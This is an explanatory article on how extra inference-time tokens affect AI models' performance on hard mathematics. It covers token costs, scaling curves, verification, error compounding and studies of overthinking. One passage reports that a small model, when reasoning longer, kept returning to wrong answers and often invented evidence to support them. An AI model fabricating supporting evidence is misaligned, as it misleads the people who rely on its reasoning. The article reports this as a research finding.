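# Inference-time compute on hard mathematics: why extra tokens help and how their returns behave

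## What is inference-time compute, and how is it spent on a mathematics problem?

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. The parameters then stay fixed, but the amount of computation per question can vary. The same model can reason for longer, try a problem several times, or review its own answer, and on many mathematics problems this improves its results.

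The other main way to improve a model's reasoning is to use more computation in training, and developers usually combine the two, as Raschka points out in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* (2025). The result is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This training usually involves reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs.

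### What a token costs

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to DeepSeek's price list, *Models & Pricing*. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. To write each token, the model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the end. It then repeats the process with the longer text. Each token needs its own pass through the network, so a longer answer takes more computation.

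A model performs about two floating-point operations per parameter for each token, according to a rule of thumb in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). This is because most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these active parameters count. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), so one token takes about 2 × 49 billion = 98 billion operations.

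A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one problem. A budget of one million output tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, allows DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 10^17 operations. DeepSeek charges $3.96 for that many output tokens at peak hours and half that off-peak. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 for the same number, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists $50. Prices are a poor measure of computation because they include whatever margin the seller can get, but for models of undisclosed size they are often the only measure available.

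The sum leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each new token to the earlier ones. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts it separately, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A single text of a million tokens contains about 500 billion pairs of tokens, while ten separate texts of 100,000 tokens contain about 50 billion in total. So the same number of tokens can take more computation in one long attempt than in ten short ones, and at extreme lengths attention becomes the largest part of the computation. To reduce this, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses the earlier text, and at a length of one million tokens it needs 27% as many operations per token as the older DeepSeek-V3.2.

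A token budget can also cover more than what the model writes. The research group Epoch AI tests models on a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath. The limit of one million tokens per problem in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* covers both input and output, so the problem statement and the results of any programs the model runs use up part of it. A model may also need several responses to use its whole budget. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers, one response can hold at most 128,000 output tokens, so writing a million would take at least eight responses.

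### One problem, several ways to spend

A classic exercise is to prove that among any n + 1 different whole numbers from 1 to 2n, one divides another. It is much easier than any problem that is hard for current models, but short enough to follow in full.

A model might begin by exploring the case n = 2, where it has to choose three numbers from 1 to 4. Either the choice includes 1, which divides everything, or it is 2, 3 and 4, and 2 divides 4. So the claim looks true. Next the model needs a method. Sorting the numbers by their remainders doesn't help, because two numbers can have the same remainder without either dividing the other. Induction (showing that each case follows from the one before) looks better.

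A chain of reasoning follows. Suppose the claim holds for the numbers up to 2n. Add two new numbers, 2n + 1 and 2n + 2, and choose n + 2 numbers from the longer list. If at most one of the new numbers is chosen, then at least n + 1 of the chosen numbers lie in the old range, where the claim holds. A careless draft would end here, leaving out the case where both new numbers are chosen.

Checking the draft would reveal the gap. The chosen numbers might include both new ones, which leaves only n in the old range, one too few. The model can revise the proof by replacing 2n + 2 with its half, n + 1. If n + 1 was already chosen, it divides 2n + 2 and the proof is done. Otherwise there are now n + 1 numbers in the old range, so one divides another. If that pair includes n + 1, then n + 1 must be the larger of the two, because its next multiple, 2n + 2, is outside the old range. The smaller number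 divides n + 1, so it also divides 2n + 2.

A separate attempt, made without seeing the draft, might instead write every chosen number as an odd number times a power of two. There are only n odd numbers up to 2n, so two of the chosen numbers share the same odd part, and the smaller divides the larger. This proof is shorter and has no awkward case. Luck partly determines which proof an attempt finds, because the model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed.

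Inference-time compute can be scaled serially, by spending more tokens on exploring, reasoning and revising within one continuous attempt, or in parallel, by spending them on separate attempts at the same problem. Epoch AI's FrontierMath set-up is serial. In the prompt, Epoch recommends that the model make a plan, consider different approaches, summarise its findings from time to time and verify the answer before submitting it. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens has to submit its answer in its next message.

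The key quantity for parallel scaling is the per-attempt success rate, p, which is the probability that one attempt at a given problem succeeds. It depends on the problem, the model and the budget for the attempt. Some rough values come from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which covers unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one of them in all six attempts, another in two of four, and two more in one of three each. It failed every time on most of the others, usually over two to five attempts. These failures don't show that p was zero, because a model with p = 10% would fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

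Making many attempts is of little use without a verifier to pick out the good ones. The verifier, which can be a model, a person or a program, judges whether an answer or proof is correct. A short program is enough for a test with an answer key, but an open question has no answer key. One remedy is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check it completely. For its Erdős problems, Epoch AI uses a checker that accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement from permitted axioms. People still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

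### How to read a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots performance against inference-time compute. The compute axis is usually logarithmic, which means that equal distances stand for equal multiplications: 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens are evenly spaced. A straight line on such a chart has the equation

score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

where b is the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens.

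Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 40% with 10,000 output tokens per problem and that b is 10 percentage points. It then scores 50% with 100,000 tokens, 60% with a million and 70% with ten million. At $50 per million tokens, these scores cost $0.50, $5, $50 and $500 per problem. The first ten-point gain costs an extra $4.50 and the last costs an extra $450. On a straight line that looks like steady progress, each equal gain therefore costs ten times as much as the one before. The expense may still be justified if the problem is valuable enough. But the line cannot continue indefinitely, if only because scores cannot exceed 100%.

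An average score of 50% could mean that the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, or that it solves each problem half the time. More attempts would help a lot in the second case but not at all in the first. A plateau, where more compute adds almost nothing, applies only to the protocol tested, so a model that gains nothing from longer reasoning might still gain from a second attempt.

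### From step-by-step prompts to hours of reasoning

The practice of spending extra tokens on a problem began with prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, which became popular in 2022, the user adds a phrase such as "think step by step", and the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This improves accuracy on complex problems but, as Raschka notes, makes each answer more expensive because it is longer.

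OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build long reasoning into o1, released in September 2024, and showed that the model's accuracy rose with the compute it spent on each question. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported that it had tried explicit search methods without success. In Raschka's reading, R1 uses more inference compute simply because it tends to write longer responses.

By July 2025, models' reasoning times had grown from seconds to hours. That month an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The host of Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three researchers behind the model, estimated a thousandfold increase in about a year, from roughly a tenth of a minute to a hundred minutes.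 Noam Brown, one of the three, said that the team had also scaled up parallel compute, but gave few details. The team spent a lot of compute on problem six, the hardest that year, but the model returned "no answer".

Brown also pointed out that testing a model that reasons for a month takes a month. This is probably one reason careful scaling curves are much more common for short budgets than for long ones.

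### The tests, and how much room they have left

The simplest tests ask for a final answer, usually a number, which a program compares with the key. A lucky guess or a faulty argument can therefore still earn the mark. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, MATH consists of harder competition questions, and AIME is an American contest for strong high-school students. These tests are close to saturated, meaning that the best models have almost no room left to improve. The top models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH when Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced *FrontierMath*. By May 2026, a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* was titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks". The tests are still useful for studying inference-time compute because their answers are easy to grade thousands of times, which suits controlled experiments.

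Competition proofs, such as those for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Olympiad, are harder to grade because the whole argument has to be right. OpenAI hired former Olympiad medallists to grade its 2025 proofs. Three of them graded each proof, and they agreed on every one. Since a model reached gold standard in 2025, Olympiad problems probably do little to distinguish the best models of late 2026.

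The FrontierMath benchmark was meant to stay difficult for models longer than earlier benchmarks had. Its problems are original and unpublished, and their answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. In November 2024, no model that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

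Less than two years later, FrontierMath is nearly saturated too. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 problems Epoch AI keeps private. It also reported 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 87% on Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

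In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so some of the rise in scores over time may come from better problems rather than better models. OpenAI's access to part of the test, which it funded, also complicates the comparison. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see and only 5 of the 28 that it could, which is some evidence that this access does not inflate OpenAI's scores.

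The remaining category is open problems, which nobody had solved when the test began. A fixed set of problems provides what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls a "denominator", the number of problems attempted, which a list of AI successes leaves out. The Erdős set has 68 conjectures. Each model gets one attempt at each of them, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. In the first results, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other leading models solved none.

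So there is still plenty of room for improvement under those limits, though fewer of the problems remain open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any budget. Many of these solutions came from one OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month.

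## Why should extra tokens help on hard mathematics in particular?

A theorem follows from definitions and axioms, so enough correct reasoning can make up for not knowing the answer. This isn't true of a fact like a stranger's date of birth, which nobody can work out by thinking for longer.

The case for spending extra tokens on hard problems rests on four further claims. A model can do only a limited amount of sequential reasoning before it writes something down. A hard problem has many plausible approaches, few of which work. Checking a proof is often easier than finding it. And in a long proof, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly raises the chance that the whole proof is right. All four claims have good support, but each has exceptions.

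### Questions of recall, for contrast

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources. For most of the models, longer reasoning did not reliably raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini answered about as many questions correctly after its reasoning tokens increased more than eightfold. Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer, mainly because they attempted questions they had previously declined. Longer reasoning did not reliably help because it only reprocesses what a model's parameters already contain, so it cannot supply an arbitrary fact that is missing from them.

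A little reasoning does help with recall, though. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think" repeated over and over. Accuracy on short factual questions rose from 20.6% with reasoning switched off to 26.2% with the filler. The benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined. Real reasoning did better than filler, largely because the model recalled related facts on the way to the answer. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has stored but cannot state directly, and only 5–15% of those it never stored.

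So extra tokens soon stop helping with recall. Mathematics also requires some recall, since a proof may depend on a half-remembered theorem, but the model has to work out most of a hard proof.

### Each token allows a fixed amount of sequential work

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another before the model picks its next token. A longer question adds parallel work but no layers. Writing a token lets the chain of operations continue, because the new token goes back in at the bottom of the stack. A model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can chain up to 600,000 layer operations. Ten separate attempts of 1,000 tokens each use about the same amount of compute, but the chain in each attempt can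 be at most 60,000 operations long.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and a list gives n rearrangements of them. The obvious way to find the final order is to apply the rearrangements one by one, and a model that writes down the order after each one needs n short notes. A model that has to answer immediately must process the whole list in a fixed number of layers, which is probably impossible if the list is long enough.

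Theorists have made the argument precise by asking how the number of written steps has to grow with n, the length of the input. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains. These are the problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve when its depth (the longest path from input to output) stays constant as the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved what written steps add:

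- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains little or nothing.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in. The cups are an example, with 120 states.
- If it grows as a polynomial in n (such as n² or n³), the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

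The proof relies on the fact that each written token can record one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that a transformer that rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, as real ones do, can use T written steps to compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps strictly enlarges the class of solvable problems.

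These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training will find them, a question that *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. The claim that a transformer cannot track the cups without written steps depends on a conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody had proved when these papers appeared. The theorems also describe only how the number of tokens grows with input length, not how many a particular problem needs. Even a polynomial number can be impractically large, since n³ is a billion for an input of 1,000 tokens.

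Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which a shallow circuit can do in parallel. The other three, including the composition of permutations, probably require sequential steps. On those three, networks that couldn't write intermediate steps needed great depth or failed, while fairly shallow networks that could write them succeeded. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts an early experiment with a similar result on ordinary word problems, in which training a model to answer GSM8K questions without intermediate steps cut its accuracy from 20.6% to 5.2%.

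Real models may need written steps even where the theory does not require them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up a list of words in a table and add the numbers beside them. A shallow circuit could in principle do this in parallel. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably handle more than six words, while the reasoning model R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Taking a majority vote over separate attempts helped only slightly.

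### Many approaches, few that work

Serial depth explains why a model needs tokens to carry out a plan, but on a hard problem the model usually has to find the plan first. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Alex Wei of OpenAI said of problem six at the 2025 Olympiad that "there's so many things you can do" and only "a very narrow path" to the proof.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plausible approach in 50 works and trying one takes 20,000 output tokens. If the model picks approaches at random, its chance of finding one that works within k tries is 1 − 0.98^k. A budget of 100,000 tokens covers five tries and gives a 10% chance of success. A million tokens cover 50 tries and raise the chance to 64%, and three million raise it to 95%. On an easy problem, the first approach would probably work, and nearly all of this budget would be wasted.

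The number of tokens needed also depends on how quickly the model drops a bad approach. If it can do so after 2,000 tokens, the average per solution falls from a million tokens to about 118,000. A stronger model may save tokens by choosing better approaches and by dropping bad ones sooner. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, had trouble with this. Bartosz Naskręcki, one of two mathematicians who tried it for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, found that on very difficult problems it started many searches with "no clear policy or strategizing".

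Extra tokens can also let a model use a laborious method in place of a clever one. In one AIME problem from the same evaluation, the parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° about the origin, and the task is to find where the new curve meets the old one in the lower right quadrant. Models applied the rotation formula, substituted one equation into the other and solved the resulting fourth-degree equation. A clever person would notice that the rotation has the same effect here as a reflection in the line y = −√3x, so the point must lie on that line and can be found by solving a quadratic equation. The longer method is valid but takes more tokens. It suits a model that calculates reliably and rarely finds the shortcut.

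### Finding a proof and checking it

A search also needs a verifier, and mathematics suits this because a solution is often much easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Computer scientists study this asymmetry as the question of P versus NP, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea of a gap between generating and verifying to that question. A checker can go through a proof one step at a time and test whether each step follows from the earlier ones, without needing to know where the step came from.

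Language models show this gap between checking and writing. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), people with mathematical training graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions, and each then judged its own. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low standard, since approving every step would give the same score on both measures. But the models exceeded it on most problems, so they were catching some of their own errors.

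The gap can close for several reasons. A bare final answer, such as the number a FrontierMath problem requires, may give the checker nothing to inspect, so it has to solve the problem again. The checker may also lack the necessary knowledge. In Hard2Verify, the weaker models approved almost every step, right or wrong. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that a model acting as verifier did little better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields.

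Gaps in an argument are particularly easy to miss. In one solution that Pandit and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The verifier, an open-weight model from ByteDance, accepted the step. In another, the verifier overlooked a missing case, much like the one in the careless draft about divisors.

A model checking a proof may also share the blind spots of whatever wrote it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained more when a model from a different family checked their work than when they checked it themselves. It also found mathematical and logical tasks easier to verify than factual ones, which is another reason extra tokens should help more in mathematics than in recall.

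### Small errors in long proofs

If each step of a proof independently has probability e of containing an error, and any error ruins the proof, then a proof of t steps is correct with probability (1 − e)^t. For 300 steps, this is about 5% at an error rate of 1% and about 74% at 0.1%. A model that makes errors in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten of them reduces its error rate to 0.1%. Checking can therefore raise its chance of success from about 5% to 74% without any new idea.

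Sinha and colleagues invert the formula to find that a task can have ln(s)/ln(1 − e) steps before the chance of success falls to a given level s, where e is the error rate per step. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes proofs about ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks negligible on short questions.

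The same formula suggests why a stronger model might profit more from extra tokens. The table gives the chance of a correct 300-step proof.

| Error rate per step | No repair | Half the errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00002% | 0.05% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 86% | 97% |

Repairing nine errors in ten raises the weakest model's chance of success by 22 percentage points and the middle model's by 69. The strongest model gains only 23 points because it was already likely to succeed. So greater strength should increase the benefit of checking only until the problem becomes easy for the model. In practice, a stronger model probably also catches a larger share of its errors, which moves it right in the table as well as down. Strength matters even more when models make separate attempts without repair. The middle model then needs about 20 attempts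 on average to produce one correct proof, while the weakest needs almost five million. Measured gains may not follow this pattern.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the middle model repairs nine errors in ten but spoils one correct step in a thousand, its final error rate is about 0.2% and its chance of success drops from 74% to 55%.

### What happens without independence

Errors tend to bunch in some attempts. Suppose the average is still three errors per 300-step proof, but they all fall in 30% of the attempts, ten in each. Then 70% of attempts are free of errors, compared with 5% if errors were independent. The Hard2Verify solutions show some bunching. Fewer than 58% of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, so with independent errors, a nine-step solution would be entirely right less than 1% of the time, but 4 of its 72 solutions, almost 6%, were entirely right. Part of this bunching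 comes from the grading, which counted any step that built on an earlier mistake as wrong.

When errors bunch together, the first attempt looks better, but repair can be much less effective. If errors are independent and each check independently catches nine in ten, a second round of checking would cut the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. But the nine errors that the model catches may be slips, such as a lost minus sign, while the tenth comes from a misunderstanding that it still has when it checks. A second round would then leave the error rate at 0.1%.

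The error rate can also rise as the text gets longer. In another version of the adding task, Sinha and colleagues supplied one word per turn and had the models keep a running total without reasoning first. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the whole record was correct, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong totals. Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong.

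If any error is fatal, the second effect doesn't change the chance of a correct proof, because the proof has already failed. It matters once the model tries to recover, because each uncorrected mistake makes the next one more likely. *LEAD* (2026) reports a similar difficulty on long puzzles made of simple steps, and notes that larger models make fewer errors per step but their errors still compound. Adding numbers is much simpler than proving theorems, so the addition experiments show how errors can spread, but not how often they do so in proofs.

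### Missing ideas and repeated mistakes

The most serious objection is that some problems need an idea the model never samples. On those problems, the model's success rate per attempt, p, is zero, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is also zero for any k.

Two problems that Grok 4 struggled with in Epoch AI's evaluation were hard in different ways. One, from the AIME, requires a long case-by-case calculation. No model had solved it in the benchmark runs, and Grok 4 got the right answer twice when Epoch AI ran it 100 times. The other, from the 2024 Olympiad, is about a snail crossing a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. A monster sends the snail back to the start, and the question is how many tries the snail needs to be certain of getting across. The answer is three,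 but the strategy is hard to find. Grok 4 failed all ten times, and several times it gave the right number with a strategy that doesn't work if two monsters are diagonally adjacent.

Ten failures alone don't show that Grok 4 lacked an idea it needed, because a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would also fail ten times in a row 82% of the time. Its repeated use of the same invalid strategy is better evidence.

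Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in January 2026 that he expected longer runs to bring more ideas but not better ones. He also doubted that the two could be sharply separated, since a new technique may consist of a hundred known things put together, which takes time, among other things. A month later, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he expected to lose a bet that AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best of 2025 by 2030. The open problems that models solved later in 2026 make it hard to maintain that they cannot have new ideas at all, though a particular model can still lack the idea that a particular problem needs.

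A model that reasons for longer can also keep repeating one mistake. Zhao and colleagues measured where final wrong answers first appeared in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. On average, they appeared 46% of the way through when the model reasoned little, and 17% of the way through when it reasoned more. With more reasoning, the model then kept returning to the wrong answer, often with invented evidence to support it. These were factual questions, and a mathematical error should be easier to expose, but a false lemma accepted early could still spoil everything the model writes afterwards.

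Suppose a model fails with a budget of 100,000 output tokens. If it is short of tokens, many attempts will reach the limit with promising approaches still untried, and raising the limit will raise its success rate. If it lacks an idea, a larger budget will produce the same few approaches again, but a one-sentence hint should lead to a proof. A successful hint doesn't prove that the model lacked the idea, because it would also save tokens for a model that could eventually have found the idea itself. If the model is stuck on its own mistake, deleting the faulty passage or starting again should be enough, without a hint.

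## What happens when a model reasons for longer?

Lengthening a single chain of reasoning usually raises a model's accuracy, though each extra thousand tokens tends to add less than the last. It is less clear whether accuracy eventually falls. Many studies report that it does, but some only compare long answers with short ones, and models write their longest answers to the problems that are hardest for them.

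### The first curves: o1 and s1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) contains the best-known early scaling curve, which plots o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute used on each question. The points lie close to a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* also noted. At its maximum setting, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, an older model without this training, averaged 12%. Much of that gap comes from o1's training. OpenAI gave no token counts for the points on the chart, so it shows how accuracy rose with compute but not how many tokens each gain required.

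Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, openly reproduced a curve of this kind. They trained s1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then controlled the length of its reasoning with a method called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer based on its reasoning so far. To prolong the reasoning, they blocked that marker when the model was about to produce it and added the word "Wait". In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry", then went through the letters again after "Wait" was added and found three.

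Budget forcing raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 15 of 30 problems (50%) to 17 (57%). At the top score, the model used an average of 7,320 reasoning tokens. The score leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Adding "Wait" twice gained one problem and adding "Hmm" twice gained none, which is only weak evidence that the choice of word matters.

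Some declines on such curves come from the limit on how much text a model can process, rather than from worse reasoning. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead asked the model to take up to 512 steps, it exceeded this limit on 12 of the 30 problems, and its score dropped sharply.

### Diminishing and negative returns

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) applied budget forcing over a wider range. They tested s1-32B and R1-32B, a DeepSeek model of the same size, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The budgets counted only reasoning tokens and ran from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. At each budget, they cut off chains that were too long and added "Wait" to those that were too short.

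| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

For R1-32B, the reported gain from each extra 500 tokens was 3.2 percentage points up to 2,000 tokens, 1.8 points from 2,000 to 4,000, and 0.9 points from 4,000 to 8,000. The gain fell to 0.1 points from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens and to −0.3 points beyond that. The best token budget depended on the problem's difficulty. On MATH problems, which are rated from 1 to 5, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

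Zhou and colleagues compared R1-32B's answers at successive token budgets to find out how often extra reasoning made it abandon a right answer. At the 1,000-token budget, the model changed its answer from wrong to right 142 times and from right to wrong 31 times. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones from 7,000 tokens onward, by 60 to 55 at 7,000 tokens and by 83 to 11 at 16,000. For s1-32B, this began earlier, at about 5,000 tokens.

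The researchers also read 80 of the harmful changes. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried a second method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the other 10, the text became repetitive or lost focus.

These figures are inconsistent. The researchers describe taking one deterministic answer per problem, so with 60 problems a score can only move in steps of 1.7 points, and the reported fall of 0.9 points is impossible. The accuracies also imply a gain of about 2.2 points per 500 tokens between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, not the reported 1.8. The counts of changed answers supposedly run from each budget up to 16,000 tokens, but 142 helpful changes and 31 harmful ones would mean a net gain of 111 right answers on a test of 60 problems. The steep rise and the flattening agree with other work and are probably real. The decline after 12,000 tokens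 and the counts of abandoned answers deserve much less weight.

Accuracy could still level off or fall for a simple reason. Suppose each further stretch of reasoning repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. If accuracy is a, the next stretch changes it by

r(1 − a) − s·a

so accuracy moves towards r/(r + s), from above as well as from below. With invented rates of r = 10% and s = 2%, it settles at 83%. A model that starts at 40% gains 5.2 points from the first stretch, and each later stretch adds 12% less than the one before. A model that starts at 95% loses 1.4 points from the first stretch. The same habit of reconsidering can therefore help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. In practice a model probably spoils fewer of its answers to easy problems, which would soften the effect.

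### Why longer answers are more often wrong

Most claims that longer reasoning does harm rest on a different kind of evidence, in which researchers let the model choose how long to reason and then check whether its longer answers are worse. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) did this in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, using 4,428 Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They compared OpenAI's o1-mini with its successor o3-mini, run at medium and high effort.

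Ballon and colleagues found that o3-mini at medium effort solved more problems than o1-mini without writing longer chains. Within each model, however, longer chains were associated with lower accuracy. After they adjusted for subject and difficulty, each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

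The same study contains evidence against the conclusion that o3-mini should reason less. Switching o3-mini from medium to high effort more than doubled its reasoning tokens, and its accuracy rose by about four points. If every 1,000 tokens really lowered its accuracy by two points, its accuracy should have dropped.

The most likely explanation is that harder problems lead to both longer answers and lower accuracy. In an invented example, half the problems on a test are easy, and a model gets 90% of them right using 5,000 tokens each. The other half are hard, and it gets 40% of them right using 20,000 tokens each. Accuracy then falls by 3.3 points per 1,000 tokens, about the same as for o1-mini. But if the model had to stop at 5,000 tokens on the hard problems, it might get only 10% of them right, so the extra tokens would be helping even though longer answers are less accurate on average.

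Models write more on harder problems. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) found that the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini grew roughly linearly with the size of the problem, and token use on Omni-MATH rose with the difficulty rating. Ballon and colleagues' adjustment for difficulty probably removes only part of this effect, because it sorts problems into four broad tiers, and problems in the same tier can differ a great deal in how hard a particular model finds them. The researchers say that models may simply reason more about problems they cannot solve, but they also suggest that longer chains may be inherently more likely to go wrong.

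The same difficulty weakens one of Zhou and colleagues' arguments. To show that budget forcing had not caused the decline they saw, they let R1-32B end its reasoning without a forced budget. It got 71.9% of its answers right when it used fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% when it used more than 12,000. But its long answers were mostly to harder problems, so this pattern would appear even if overthinking did not exist. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) likewise found that longer chains often went with lower accuracy on proofs, but it compared different areas of mathematics, some of which are harder for a model.

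### Comparing answers to the same question

One way to hold difficulty constant is to have the model answer the same question many times and compare its long answers with its short ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) did this for R1 on AIME 2024 and found several problems where accuracy rose with length to a peak and then fell. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a similar peak on questions that a model could answer only some of the time. The peak was at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers. Length made little difference on questions that were easy or far too hard for the model.

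Luck can still distort these comparisons. A run that happens to start with a good approach finishes early, while one that starts badly has to backtrack, which makes it both longer and more likely to fail. Controlling for a question's difficulty does not control for whether the model got stuck on a particular run, an objection raised on the LessWrong page *Inverse scaling in test time compute*.

Suppose that on one problem 60% of runs start well, finish within 4,000 tokens and are right 95% of the time. The other 40% start badly and are still wrong at 4,000 tokens, but half of them recover by 10,000. The short answers are more accurate than the long ones, yet a limit of 4,000 tokens would reduce the overall success rate from 77% to 57% because it would cut off the runs that would have recovered.

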